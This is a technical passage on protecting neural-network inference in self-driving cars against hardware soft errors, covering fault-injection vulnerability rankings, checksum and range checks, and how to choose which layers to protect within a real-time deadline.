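The gap between confidences is known only after an inference finishes. In *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing*, Xue, Liu and colleagues (2024) predict beforehand which inputs and layers are vulnerable. They inject faults offline and label an input or layer as vulnerable if the faults reduce accuracy by more than the average. They then train a small second network to predict these labels from a shrunken copy of the image and of each layer's weights. In the car, the system would apply strict checks to the vulnerable inputs and layers and relax the checks on the rest.

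On five combinations of network and dataset, this took 42% less computation for protection than a fixed selection of layers, with no loss of reliability. The saving in time is much smaller, because the checks were cheap to begin with. For YOLO, the times per image were:

| | Without protection | Checks everywhere | Adaptive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 11.65 ms | 11.65 ms | 11.65 ms |
| Predictor | – | – | 0.31 ms |
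| Checks | – | 1.62 ms | 0.57 ms |
| Total | 11.65 ms | 13.27 ms | 12.52 ms |

The total is 5.6% lower than with checks everywhere, and the other four combinations saved between 3% and 5%. But if the predictor marked an image and every layer as vulnerable, the car would run the predictor on top of all the checks, which would take 1.93 milliseconds instead of 1.62. Difficult images are likely to be both vulnerable and slow to process, so an engineer with a hard deadline should reserve time for this worst case. The method then saves energy on easy frames, or frees time for less urgent work, but creates no extra slack.

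### Do the findings hold for transformers?

Many newer driving models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention step, which combines information from different parts of the input, and a few large matrix multiplications. Most of the detailed injection studies from 2026 tested language models on text, so their results apply only indirectly to driving.

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, injected single bit flips into three language models with 4 to 9 billion weights. Errors did the most damage in the last three or four blocks, where few later steps remain to dampen them. In the final block, the down-projection was the most vulnerable step. This multiplication condenses a long list of numbers into a shorter one, which concentrates any error. The step that expands the list was the most robust.

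The differences between blocks were small. On one set of multiple-choice questions, the model Phi scored between 81.3% and 82.2% with an error in one of its first 29 blocks, and about 80.3% with an error in one of the last three. The differences between types of multiplication were more useful. The researchers prevented 80 to 90% of the loss in accuracy by checking only the multiplications that shorten the list or keep its length, which make up about 31% of the matrix arithmetic.

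In *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits in the instructions of a real GPU, which can corrupt memory addresses and crash the program. In one version of Llama 3.2, the first block was far more vulnerable than the others, with an error rate of almost 30%. In several other models, the vulnerable blocks were scattered. The output head, which converts the final block's result into a choice of word, was the most vulnerable component in all six models.

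The idea that late errors have little chance to fade could explain why the output head is vulnerable, but not why the first block is. Differences in method may explain part of the disagreement. Huang and colleagues always flipped the same bit at the same place in each block, whereas Chai and colleagues chose instructions at random. Chai and colleagues also made only 5,000 injections per model, or about 180 for each of the 28 blocks in that version of Llama 3.2, and used a single example for most tasks.

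A transformer's vulnerability to errors also varies over time. Huang and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, computing errors were most harmful while the model produced its first token, which often determines the answer. Producing that token twice and comparing the results caught 82% of the harmful errors and delayed the first token by only 3.4%. An early token might have a similar influence in a driving model that writes a short text before planning a path, but the finding may not apply to a model that produces only a path.

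*Zero Memory Overhead Approach for Protecting Vision Transformer Parameters* (2025) reports that larger vision transformers, which process images, lost more accuracy when bits flipped in their weights. Chai and colleagues found the opposite trend in language models, where a fault was less likely to cause a wrong output or a crash in the larger model within each family. The two results are compatible because the vision study flipped a fixed share of all bits, so larger models received more errors, while Chai and colleagues compared models with one error each.

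The idea of partial protection therefore carries over to transformers, because a few components cause a large share of the harm. However, vulnerability rankings from convolutional networks do not apply to transformers, and even two transformers of the same family can differ, so an engineer has to test the actual driving model. A later section describes how AegisDNN, a system for protecting networks under deadlines, uses such a layer profile.

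### How a ranking can mislead

Fault tests can be unrealistic when they flip a bit in a neuron's finished value. This is quick to simulate, but real faults occur in circuits. A flipped bit in a register may do nothing because the next multiplication is by zero, or it may corrupt many neurons because the chip uses the register repeatedly. Tonetto and colleagues compared injecting faults into neuron values with injecting them into circuits. They tested ten networks on a simulated accelerator that multiplies numbers in an eight-by-eight grid. To save time, they simulated the circuits only for the small piece of work that contained the fault and ran the rest as ordinary software. This took only 6% longer than injecting faults in software alone.

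| Network | Wrong answers, faults in software | Wrong answers, faults in circuits |
|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T (a vision transformer) | 9.95% | 0.91% |
| MobileNetV2 | 2.67% | 1.00% |
| ResNeXt64 | 1.02% | 0.19% |
| GoogLeNet | 0.97% | 0.61% |

On average, the software test overstated vulnerability by a factor of 5.3, so an engineer who used its rates to decide how much protection to add would add too much. The ranking of networks also changed with the type of test. DeiT-T appeared almost four times as vulnerable as MobileNetV2 in software, but was slightly less vulnerable when the faults were in the circuits. These results compare whole networks, but the ranking of layers could change in the same way, because layers use the multipliers differently.

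Mahmoud and colleagues found that the ranking of feature maps by vulnerability stayed stable when they replaced single bit flips with random values. In the classifier AlexNet, the total vulnerability rose from 0.0062 to as much as 0.0155, but each feature map's share of it barely changed. Each of their fault models altered only one neuron at a time, so the result is weak evidence about circuit faults that alter many.

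The effect of a fault also depends on whether it hits the weights or the feature maps. In *FT-DeepNets*, Baek, Chen and colleagues set random values to zero in SSD-MobileNet, an object detector with a normal accuracy of 67.5%. Errors in 10% of the feature-map values lowered accuracy to about 62%, while errors in 10% of the weights lowered it to zero. A ranking based on errors in feature maps is therefore a poor guide for a chip whose weight memory has no ECC.

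Too few inputs are another problem, and the margin of error won't reveal it. Sterpone, Sonza Reorda and colleagues, from the Politecnico di Torino and NVIDIA, caution that sampled fault injection is accurate only under specific assumptions. One is that the injections are independent. Suppose an engineer makes 10,000 injections but uses only 20 images, with 500 injections each. If differences between the images account for 5% of the variation in the outcomes, the test is worth only

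10,000 / (1 + 499 × 0.05) ≈ 385

independent injections. The worst-case margin is then 5 percentage points instead of 1. Picking a new image for every injection avoids this at little cost. The images also have to include night, rain and crowded streets, where the network is less confident.

Vulnerability results for one number format may not hold for another. Floating-point formats such as float16 include an exponent, which sets the number's scale. In a 32-bit example from Chai and colleagues, flipping the top exponent bit turned about 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. In GPT-2, flips of this bit caused silent corruption in 23.4% of runs, roughly 26 times the rate for low-order bits. A bit flip can't change an eight-bit integer by that much. Consistent with this, Huang and colleagues found integers the most robust format, followed by float16, float32 and bfloat16, a 16-bit format with a larger exponent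 than float16.

The vision-transformer study excluded flips of the top exponent bit because they often produce infinite or undefined values. This keeps the simulation running but removes the most harmful single-bit error from the results. The ranking from Mahmoud and colleagues stayed the same in a floating-point format, but only with the injected values limited to the network's normal range. If the car has no range check to enforce this limit, an engineer who switches from integers to floating-point numbers should repeat the injections.

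## Checks that cost less than a second copy

Ranking layers by vulnerability takes a lot of testing, and the ranking can change with the chip, the number format or the version of the network. Engineers could skip the ranking if a check took little enough computation to run on every layer. The best candidate is the checksum check, which compares a sum over a layer's output with the same sum predicted from its inputs.

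### Deriving the checksum

Software usually computes a layer's weighted sums as a matrix product, C = AB. In a convolutional layer, each row of A holds the input numbers under the filter at one position, and each column of B holds the weights of one filter. Each column of C is then one feature map. The entry in row *i* and column *j* of C is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

Adding up all the entries in column *j* gives

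Σ_i C_ij = Σ_k (Σ_i A_ik) B_kj

The bracket on the right is the sum of column *k* of A. The column sums of C must therefore equal the row vector of A's column sums multiplied by B, and the program can calculate this prediction without using C.

Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The column sums of A are 4 and 6, so the predicted sums are 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. A bit flip then changes one entry of C from 22 to 30:

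| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted sum | 62 | 72 |
| Sum of the correct C | 19 + 43 = 62 | 22 + 50 = 72 |
| Sum of the corrupted C | 19 + 43 = 62 | 30 + 50 = 80 |

The mismatch shows that the second column contains an error of 8, but not which row it is in. *V-ABFT* (Gao, Hua and Chen, 2026) locates the error with a second sum that multiplies each entry by its position. The predicted weighted sum for the second column is 122, but the corrupted column gives 1 × 30 + 2 × 50 = 130. Dividing this difference of 8 by the first difference, also 8, gives 1, so the error is in row 1. The program subtracts 8 from that entry and continues without recomputation. This works only if the column contains a single error.

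If A has *M* rows and *K* columns and B has *N* columns, computing their product C takes *MKN* multiplications, each followed by an addition. The check takes about *MK* additions to sum the columns of A, *KN* multiplications to predict the column sums of C, and *MN* additions to compute the actual sums. When all three dimensions are 1,000, the check takes about 3 million steps and the product takes a billion, so the check adds about 0.3%.

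The saving disappears if A has only one row, as in a fully connected layer (one that links every input to every output) processing a single image. The column sums of A are then just A, so multiplying them by B repeats the whole layer. Sharif, Mueller-Gritschneder and colleagues, in *Efficient Software-Implemented HW Fault Tolerance for TinyML Inference in Safety-critical Applications*, ran into this problem with small networks for drones. Their solution amounts to checking instead that the row sums of C equal A multiplied by the row sums of B. Since B contains the weights, the engineer can calculate its row sums in advance. In a network made up mainly of fully connected layers, this change and a less compute-intensive way to protect the steps after each multiplication cut the extra instructions from 136% to 10.5%.

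Stored row sums also let the row check detect a weight that changes in memory after the engineer has calculated the sums. The column check cannot detect this change, because its prediction and the product both use the corrupted weight.

### Rounding errors and false alarms

With integers, the two sums match exactly unless there is an error. With floating-point numbers, rounding makes them differ slightly even when the chip works correctly, so the check needs a threshold high enough to avoid false alarms but low enough to catch real errors.

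The textbook threshold comes from a mathematical bound on rounding errors, which no longer holds for 16-bit numbers and long sums. Khosla (2026), in *Calibrating the Checksum*, therefore measured the rounding differences in 20,000 fault-free multiplications of 4,096-by-4,096 matrices in bfloat16. From these, Khosla extrapolated a threshold that a healthy GPU should exceed only once in a million multiplications. Flipping bits in the output then gave these detection rates:

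| Flipped bit | Detected |
|---|---|
| Exponent | 304 of 400 |
| Sign | 156 of 200 |
| Upper digits | 10 of 200 |
| Lowest three digits | 0 of 200 |

The flips in the last row matter least because they changed a value by about 3% at most. The missed exponent flips are more worrying, although some of them probably did little harm too, because a flip that shrinks a small number to almost zero changes the sum only by that number.

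Gao and colleagues detected every flip of the four highest exponent bits, compared with 83% in Khosla's test, but at most 20% of flips of the lowest exponent bit. Their main test used rows of 256 entries instead of 4,096, which may explain part of the difference from Khosla's result. They also recommend checking the sums before the chip rounds them to 16 bits. Many accelerators add up products in 32 bits and round only the final result, and a check before rounding can detect errors about 1,000 times smaller. To add this check, the engineer has to modify the multiplication program itself.

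The number of values in each sum also matters. Khosla's first version compared a single total for the whole matrix and detected only 45% of exponent flips and no sign flips. Comparing each row separately gave the results in the table. Khosla also found a programming mistake that is easy to repeat. Some flips produced infinite or undefined values, for which the test "is the difference greater than the threshold?" returned false, so the program has to treat any such value as an error.

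At one false alarm per million multiplications, a network that performs 50 multiplications per frame at ten frames a second would raise a false alarm about every 33 minutes. The accelerator in the earlier FIT calculation has a real output-corrupting error only about once in 71 million hours. Almost every alarm would therefore be false, so the car needs a quick and harmless response, such as recomputing one layer. Gao and colleagues saw no false alarms in 100,000 trials per configuration, but by the rule for tests without failures, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 100,000, or one every 67 seconds at 500 checks a second.

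Some errors escape detection at any threshold. Two errors in the same column can cancel out, for example if 22 becomes 30 and 50 becomes 42. If A is already corrupted when the layer starts, the product and the prediction both use the wrong values, so they agree. In tests by Ma and colleagues (2025), which Khosla cites, checksums in 32-bit arithmetic failed to flag the corruption on 14 of 15 faulty production servers. They attribute this to errors small enough to be mistaken for rounding. This result is a reason not to rely on checksums for permanent faults, which can cause smaller errors than a flipped exponent bit does.

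### Layers that wait for memory

An extra 0.3% of operations does not mean 0.3% more time. A GPU needs both arithmetic and data from memory, and each layer is limited by whichever takes longer. A layer's arithmetic intensity is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. The layer spends its time waiting for memory if

operations ÷ bytes moved < GPU operations per second ÷ GPU bytes per second

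The NVIDIA T4, a GPU designed for inference, can perform 65 trillion 16-bit operations a second and move 320 billion bytes a second to or from memory. A layer must therefore perform about 203 operations per byte to keep the arithmetic units busy. A fully connected layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs performs only about one, because it reads 2 million bytes of weights and performs 2 million operations. Reading the weights takes 6.3 microseconds and the arithmetic takes 0.03, so the arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Extra arithmetic on numbers already on the chip adds almost no time to such a layer, but a check that reads more data from memory slows it down.

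*Arithmetic-Intensity-Guided Fault Tolerance for Neural Network Inference on GPUs* (Kosaian and Rashmi, 2021) uses this idea to choose a checksum method for each layer. The intensity of ResNet-50's layers ranged from 1 to 511 operations per byte on high-definition images, so one network can contain layers on both sides of the limit. More layers tend to be held back by memory speed on newer chips, because arithmetic has sped up more than memory. The T4's predecessor had a limit of only 58 operations per byte.

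Kosaian and Rashmi compared two methods. The first, from *Making Convolutions Resilient via Algorithm-Based Error Detection Techniques* (Hari, Sullivan and colleagues at NVIDIA, 2020), calculates one checksum for the whole layer. Fast inference software combines several steps into one kernel, so ReLU may change the raw sums before they reach memory. The method therefore adds up the output inside the kernel that computes it. A separate kernel then compares the totals and can do so while the next layer runs. This method needs the least arithmetic but moves some additional data.

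The second method checks much smaller pieces of the computation. A GPU divides a matrix product into small blocks and gives each one to a thread, the smallest unit of work. Each thread checks its own block using numbers it has already loaded, so the check adds no memory traffic, although many threads waste arithmetic calculating the same sums. Kosaian and Rashmi also tried repeating all the multiplications within each thread. The duplicate results took up so much of the chip's fast storage that fewer threads could run at once, and a version that avoided this was still slower than the checksum.

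Before the network goes into use, their system times both methods on each layer and keeps the faster one. In tests on square matrices, the thread method added up to 6.5 times less time than the whole-layer method when the matrices were small. For large matrices, the whole-layer method added up to 14 times less. The table shows the extra running time on two complete networks, on a T4 with 16-bit numbers:

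| Network | Whole-layer method only | Faster method for each layer |
|---|---|---|
| Wide-ResNet-50, a large image classifier | 5.3% | 3.5% |
| Coral, a small network for analysing video | 17% | 4.6% |

These times are averages, not worst cases, and cover only layers that consist of matrix products. Kosaian and Rashmi also assume that other mechanisms protect memory and control logic. They measured how much time the checks add. Khosla's result suggests that checking a single total per layer would miss many errors. The thread method compares much smaller sums, so it may detect more errors as well as take less time on layers whose speed is limited by memory access.

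Later work has extended checksums to more chips and networks. On Huawei's Ascend 910B AI accelerator, the system by Gao and colleagues made matrix products take 12% longer on average, and calculating the thresholds accounted for less than 2 percentage points of that. *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers* (2025) covers attention, which applies softmax, a non-linear step, between two matrix products. Its method treats the softmax output as matrix A and checks the second product in the usual way.

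Memory access often limits the speed of large language models, and Huang and colleagues object that checksums on every layer would add to the memory traffic. This is one reason they check only about 31% of the matrix arithmetic. They estimated the saving by counting operations, so it is unclear how much time their selection saves. The thread method adds no memory traffic, so it might remove part of the problem they raise.

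### The steps after the multiplication

Checksums do not cover the steps that follow a layer's multiplication: adding a constant to each sum, applying the activation function and, often, converting the result to a smaller number format.

Sharif and colleagues tested checksums on a simulated microcontroller by flipping bits in its registers. In the convolutional layers of an image classifier, checksums reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 27% to 1.9%. All the remaining failures came from the steps after the multiplication. Running those steps twice reduced the share to 0.08% but increased the instruction overhead for these layers from 4.7% to 10.5%.

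The overhead was much higher for depth-wise convolutions, which many small networks use to save computation. Each filter in such a layer processes only one input feature map, so each output value takes little arithmetic and the check is large in comparison. Full protection increased the number of instructions by 56 to 61% in these layers and by 10.5 to 25% in complete networks.

Sharif and colleagues roughly halved the overhead for the three convolutional networks by removing the protections for single output values. Between 1% and 1.5% of faults then changed the output values, but hardly any changed the chosen class. This works well for a classifier but is riskier for a network that outputs positions or steering angles.

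### Range checks

A range check compares each value with the largest one the layer normally produces. If the value is larger, the program replaces it with the limit or with zero, or abandons the frame. Range checks defend well against flips in the upper exponent bits.

Fernandes dos Santos, Carro and Rech, in *Understanding and Improving GPUs’ Reliability Combining Beam Experiments with Fault Simulation*, added range checks to the max-pooling layers of YOLOv1, an early version of the YOLO object detector. In normal operation, no value entering these layers exceeded 21.15. They set each limit at ten times the normal maximum and exposed the GPU to a neutron beam. The range checks detected 98% of the silent errors, so most of these errors must have produced very large values. Checksums on the convolutional layers dealt with about 60%. A beam test on a real GPU is stronger evidence than simulated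 bit flips, but this network and GPU are both old. The program also dropped the frame after each detection, so a car would have to wait for the next frame.

Neurons in the same layer have different normal maximums, so a single limit high enough for the most active neuron lets through errors in the others. *FitAct* (Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues, 2021) gives every neuron its own limit, learned in a short additional training phase that leaves the network's weights unchanged. In a test on ResNet50, which has an accuracy of 95.0% without faults, flipping bits at a rate of 3 per million reduced accuracy to 84.8% with individual limits and to 52.5% with an earlier method that uses one limit per layer. Running time increased by less than 12%. If the fault rate applies to every bit of the weights, the network had more than 2,000 errors at once, so the result is weak evidence of how well individual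 limits protect against a single soft error.

Range checks help little with 8-bit numbers. Sharif and colleagues point out that the values in such networks fill the whole range from −128 to 127, so no value is implausibly large. A range check would miss the bit flip that turned −5 into 123 in an earlier example.

### A second copy in lower precision

A second copy adds less overhead if it uses shorter numbers. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues ran programs in 64-bit arithmetic with a 32-bit copy alongside. They rounded the 64-bit results to 32 bits, compared them with the copy's results, and treated a large difference as an error. Many GPUs have separate circuits for the two formats, so the copy could use circuits that would otherwise be idle.

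In the headline result, the copy detected up to 86% of errors and added 13% to running time and 24% to energy use. The 86% appears to come from microbenchmarks, which repeat a single type of instruction under the neutron beam. On larger programs, the copy detected between 55% and 76% of errors and added up to 35% to running time. Ordinary duplication detected more than 95% of errors in the same programs but added 70 to 90% to running time.

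The result may not carry over to neural networks, because the programs were scientific and financial calculations. Driving networks usually run in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic already. GPUs typically process 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, often on the same circuits, so an 8-bit copy of the 40-millisecond example network would take about 20 milliseconds, more than the 15 milliseconds of slack. The 8-bit copy would also give slightly different answers on healthy hardware, so the check would need a wider threshold and would miss more errors.

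### A small network that supervises a large one

*ESupNNet* (Cano-Páez, Entrena and Lindoso, 2026) leaves the original network unchanged and checks only its final scores. A fault-free classifier tends to give related classes similar scores. For instance, a network that recognises handwritten digits may also give 3 a fairly high score when the image shows a 5. An error in a weight can change the top class without producing the pattern of scores that normally accompanies that class. A small supervising network learns to recognise such mismatches from examples created by fault injection.

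The method was tested on five image classifiers by flipping one bit at a time in the weights and biases (the constants that a layer adds to its sums). The supervisor detected between 91.5% and 95.4% of the resulting wrong answers. It has 0.3 to 1.1% as many parameters as the network it supervises. The version for ResNet-50 performs about 275,000 multiplications, compared with roughly 4 billion in ResNet-50, so it should run quickly, although the paper gives no running times.

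False alarms are a serious problem for a car. The supervisor raised an alarm on 2.6% to 12% of correct answers, depending on the classifier. At ten frames a second, even the lowest rate means a false alarm about every four seconds. Cano-Páez and colleagues suggest reloading the weights and repeating the inference after an alarm, but the example car does not have time for that. They also tested only images that the healthy network classifies correctly, so the alarm rate on difficult images is unknown. The method targets errors in stored weights, which ECC already protects in many safety-critical chips. It could still be useful for finding a weight that stays corrupted, if the car waits for many alarms in a short time before it responds.

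### Could every layer have a check?

The table compares the four checks. The time costs come from different hardware and networks, so small differences between them mean little.

| Check | Faults caught | Faults missed | Extra time | Corrects or detects | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checksum | Most large errors in matrix products | Small errors, corrupted inputs, errors after the multiplication | 3.5–4.6% on a T4 with the faster method per layer; 12% on an Ascend 910B | Detects; a weighted sum can correct a single error | None |
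| Range check | Implausibly large values | Wrong values within the normal range; most errors in 8-bit networks | Under 12% with a limit per neuron | Limits the damage, or detects | None for limits per layer; a short extra phase for limits per neuron |
| Copy in lower precision | 55–86% of errors, in programs other than neural networks | Errors too small to show in the shorter format | 13–35% | Detects | None |
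| ESupNNet | 91–95% of wrong classes caused by weight errors | Errors that leave a plausible pattern of scores | Not measured | Detects | None for the main network; the supervisor needs training |

The example car has time for checksums on every layer. They would add 3.5 to 12% to the network's 40 milliseconds, or 1.4 to 4.8 of the 15 milliseconds available. The checks that Xue and colleagues ran on every layer of YOLO, described in the previous section, added 14%, or 5.6 milliseconds here. Even that would leave at least 9 milliseconds for recomputing a layer after an alarm. If the network has 50 layers of equal size, recomputing one takes less than a millisecond, so a false alarm every half hour would do no harm. The engineer therefore doesn't need to rank the layers to catch large errors in the network's matrix products.

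The ranking is still useful for errors that checksums miss. If there isn't enough time to duplicate the steps after every multiplication, engineers should start with the layers where an error is most likely to change the answer. The same applies to moderate errors below the threshold, which only a second copy would reveal. Checksums catch some faults in control logic, such as a multiplication that never runs and leaves zeros in the output. They miss a fault that loads the wrong image, because the predicted checksum is computed from that image too.

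The engineer still has to choose which checks to run when there is less time. With 3 milliseconds of slack, the car could not run checks that take 4.8 milliseconds, and fully protecting a network with many depth-wise layers would take far longer than that. The engineer would then have to compare, for each layer, the time a check takes with the errors it prevents.

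## Choosing which layers to protect within the deadline

Choosing checks for a network is an optimisation problem. The aim is to catch as many harmful errors as possible within the slack.

### The knapsack problem

Each layer *i* has a share *pᵢ* of the network's vulnerability, which the engineer measures by fault injection. A check on that layer catches a share *cᵢ* of its harmful errors and adds up to *tᵢ* milliseconds in the worst case. For a layer without a check, both are zero. The engineer picks one option for each layer to

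maximise Σ pᵢcᵢ, subject to Σ tᵢ + r ≤ S

where *S* is the slack and *r* is the time reserved for responding to a failed check, which a later section covers. The first sum is the coverage of the whole network.

Choosing which layers to protect within the deadline is a knapsack problem, named after a hiker who wants to pack the most valuable set of items without exceeding a weight limit. Here, the weight of a check is the time it takes, and its value is the vulnerability it removes.

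Joshi, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *FastFlip*, use the same approach to decide which instructions of an ordinary program to duplicate, but they fix the share of harmful errors that the protection must catch and look for the selection that adds the least running time. This version suits an engineer who starts from a FIT target, because it shows how much slack the car needs.

Both versions assume that the checks' values and running times can be summed. Summing the values is valid if only one error occurs at a time and each check works independently of the others. The running times add if the checks run one after another, but a GPU with idle units may finish a second copy in less than its full time. The sum then overestimates the time needed, which doesn't risk missing the deadline but leaves some of the available time unused.

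### Five layer groups and 15 milliseconds

Suppose the 40-millisecond example network consists of five groups of layers, which run in order from A to E. The figures are illustrative:

| Group | Worst-case time | Share of vulnerability | Share per millisecond |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 ms | 15% | 1.3% |
| B | 10 ms | 10% | 1.0% |
| C | 8 ms | 20% | 2.5% |
| D | 6 ms | 25% | 4.2% |
| E | 4 ms | 30% | 7.5% |

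Duplicating a group adds its full running time, and we assume for simplicity that it catches every error in the group. With 15 milliseconds of slack and no reserve, the car gets the most coverage by duplicating D and E, which takes 10 milliseconds and covers 55% of the vulnerability. The remaining 5 milliseconds are not enough to duplicate any other group. Adding C would raise the coverage to 75% but take 18 milliseconds in total.

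Checksums change the result considerably. The table assumes that a checksum takes 15% of a group's running time and catches 90% of its harmful errors:

| Selection | Added time | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate D and E | 10 ms | 55% |
| Checksums on all groups except B | 4.5 ms | 81% |
| Checksums on all groups | 6 ms | 90% |
| Duplicate D and E, checksums on the rest | 14.5 ms | 95.5% |
| Duplicate C, D and E, checksums on the rest | 21.3 ms | 97.5% |

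The best selection that fits into 15 milliseconds has 95.5% coverage. Most of that comes from the checksums, which achieve 90% in the first 6 milliseconds. The next 8.5 milliseconds add only 5.5 percentage points, so an engineer might reasonably stop at 90% and keep the other 9 milliseconds in reserve.

The coverage needed depends on the failure-rate target. The accelerator in the earlier FIT calculation needed 79%, which checksums on all groups except B would provide. If its network were as sensitive as the one for traffic signs, it would need 96%, and no selection of groups in this example could reach that within 15 milliseconds. The car would then need about 21 milliseconds of slack, a faster chip, or a smaller network.

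Checksums may catch fewer than the assumed 90% of harmful errors. In Khosla's test, they caught about 77% of the flips in exponent and sign bits. Duplication adds more coverage when checksums catch fewer errors. If they caught 75% of harmful errors here, checksums alone would give 75% coverage and the mixed selection 88.8%, so the duplicates would add almost 14 percentage points instead of 5.5.

Errors in the estimated vulnerability shares matter less when every group has a checksum. If C really had 25% of the vulnerability and D had 20%, duplicating D and E would cover 50% instead of 55%, and the engineer should have chosen C and E. Checksums on all groups would still cover 90%, because that figure does not depend on how the vulnerability is divided among them.

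Errors in the timing estimates matter more. An earlier section showed that the slack falls to 6.5 milliseconds if the network and the other programs all take 10% longer than estimated. Checksums on every group would then take 6.6 milliseconds, so even they would no longer fit. Leaving out group B would reduce coverage to 81%.

### Exact and greedy searches

With three options for each of five groups, there are 243 combinations, and a computer can try them all. For 50 layers there are about 7 × 10²³, so the engineer needs a better method. Dynamic programming builds up the answer one layer at a time. It fills in a table in which best(*i*, *w*) is the highest coverage that the first *i* layers can reach within *w* milliseconds:

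best(i, w) = the largest value of best(i − 1, w − tᵢ) + pᵢcᵢ over all options for layer i

For 50 layers and 15 milliseconds in steps of 0.01 milliseconds, the table has 75,000 entries, which takes a fraction of a second to fill. The program should round every check's time up to the next step so that the selection cannot exceed the slack. Rounding up wastes at most half a millisecond over 50 layers.

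A greedy search is simpler. It adds the most attractive layer first, then the next most attractive, until no more layers fit. In the example, this also leads to D and E, because the most vulnerable groups happen to be the quickest to run. Suppose instead that A has 30% of the vulnerability and E has 15%, and that duplication is the only option. The result then depends on the method:

- Picking the most vulnerable group first selects A, which takes 12 milliseconds and leaves no room for another group. The coverage is 30%.
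- Picking the group with the highest share per millisecond selects D and E, for a coverage of 40%.
- Trying all combinations selects C and D, which take 14 milliseconds and cover 45%.

Ranking layers by share per millisecond loses at most the value of the first layer that does not fit within the deadline, so the loss is small in a network with many small layers. The loss from ranking by vulnerability alone has no such limit.

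*R2F* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2021) triplicates selected layers on small accelerators in connected devices, with an upper limit on the extra computation. It selects the layers with a greedy search. At each step, it measures the network's accuracy under simulated errors with each remaining layer added in turn to the selection, and keeps the layer that gives the highest accuracy, regardless of how much computation that layer adds. The search stops at the first layer that would exceed the limit, even if a smaller one would still fit.

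This search measures whole selections of layers, so it does not have to assume that the layers' individual values can be added together. Choosing 5 of 50 layers in ResNet50 takes 240 measurements of about 16 seconds each, or 64 minutes. Testing every combination would take more than two million measurements, or 392 days. But each measurement uses only 1,000 inferences, so its margin of error can be as much as 3 percentage points, and the order of two similar layers may be due to chance. For a system with a deadline, an engineer could improve the search by dividing each gain in accuracy by the time that protecting the layer adds.

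Xu and colleagues also retrained their networks with the accelerator's errors present, which adds no running time. With one bit in 10,000 wrong, triplicating every layer of the retrained networks raised accuracy by another 4.97 percentage points but took 200% more computation. When the extra computation was limited to 50%, the gain was 2.01 points, about 40% of the full gain with a quarter of the extra computation. Voting after every layer worked better than voting once at the end because errors from early layers had less chance to build up. The 50% limit applies to the amount of computation, not the worst-case running time, so it does not guarantee that the network meets a deadline.

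Items can be ranked by importance alone if protecting each one takes the same resources. In *Efficient Triple Modular Redundancy for Reliability Enhancement of DNNs Using Explainable AI*, Soroush, Shirazi and Raji (2025) store three copies of the most important 1% of a network's weights, which all take up the same space. They calculate importance by tracing the network's output back through its layers, which is much quicker than fault injection. In AlexNet, accuracy fell by at most 2% with this selection, but dropped below 30% when they protected the weights with the largest values instead. However, they flipped bits in the weights that their own method had marked as critical, which favours that method.

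### When neighbouring layers share costs

Some protections run on separate hardware, so the data has to move there and back. Suppose each move takes 1 millisecond in the five-group example. Duplicating C and D takes 14 milliseconds plus 2 for the moves. Duplicating C and E takes 12 milliseconds plus 4 for the moves, because the data has to come back for D and then leave again for E. Both selections now take 16 milliseconds and no longer fit within the deadline, whereas duplicating D and E takes 12 in total.

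The value of protecting a layer can also depend on its neighbours. If an unprotected layer feeds a protected one, the protected layer may compute correctly on a wrong input. Protecting both layers also secures the data that passes between them, so protecting the pair is worth more than the sum of the two layers' separate values. Dynamic programming can handle both effects if the table also records whether the previous layer is protected, which only doubles its size. A greedy search may miss such a pair because protecting either layer alone seems to bring little benefit.

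### Several networks on one processor

A check that fits into one network's slack can still make another network late if the two share a processor. A schedulability test shows in advance whether all the tasks can meet their deadlines together. The simplest test requires their utilisations to add up to no more than 100%, but passing it does not guarantee that every task finishes on time.

Suppose the example car adds an 8-millisecond network that finds lane markings, once per frame, with a deadline of 40 milliseconds. The object detector must finish within 55 milliseconds, because the other programs need 45 of the 100 milliseconds in each frame. With the best selection of checks, the detector takes 54.5 milliseconds. The two networks use only 62.5% of the GPU's time, but if both are ready at the same time and the lane network runs first, the detector finishes after 62.5 milliseconds, 7.5 milliseconds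 late.

A stricter test detects this problem. It sorts the waiting tasks by deadline and requires, for every task *k*,

C₁ + C₂ + … + C_k ≤ D_k

where *C* is a task's remaining worst-case time and *D* the time until its deadline. The lane network passes, since 8 is less than 40. The detector fails with the duplicates but passes with checksums alone, because 8 + 46 is 54. The new network has therefore used up the slack that the duplicates needed.

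One of the schedulers compared in *Hard and Soft Real-Time DNN Inference Scheduling on Heterogeneous Multi-Accelerator Systems* (2026) uses this test. Another starts a layer with a soft deadline only if the whole layer fits into the slack left by the hard deadlines, because it cannot interrupt the layer later. The same rule would suit optional checks that a car runs only when there is time left in a frame.

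If urgent tasks repeat at short intervals, they may interrupt a longer one several times. With one such task, the longest response time *R* satisfies

R = C + B + ⌈R/T⌉ × H

where *C* is the longer task's own worst-case time and *B* the longest it can wait for a less urgent task that cannot be interrupted. The urgent task takes *H* and repeats every *T*, and the brackets mean rounding up. Because *R* appears on both sides, the engineer starts with a low estimate and repeats the calculation until the result stops changing. For example, take a 30-millisecond network that may wait 5 milliseconds and yields to an 8-millisecond task every 40. One interruption gives 30 + 5 + 8 = 43 milliseconds. That is long enough for a second interruption, which gives 51. A third would not start until 80 milliseconds, so the answer is 51.

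### How AegisDNN selects layers

*AegisDNN* (Xiang, Wang and colleagues, 2021) combines layer selection with schedulability tests to protect networks against deliberate faults, in which an attacker changes values in memory. It runs unprotected layers on a GPU and protected layers in an enclave, a secure mode of the main processor that encrypts its memory and detects unauthorised changes to it.

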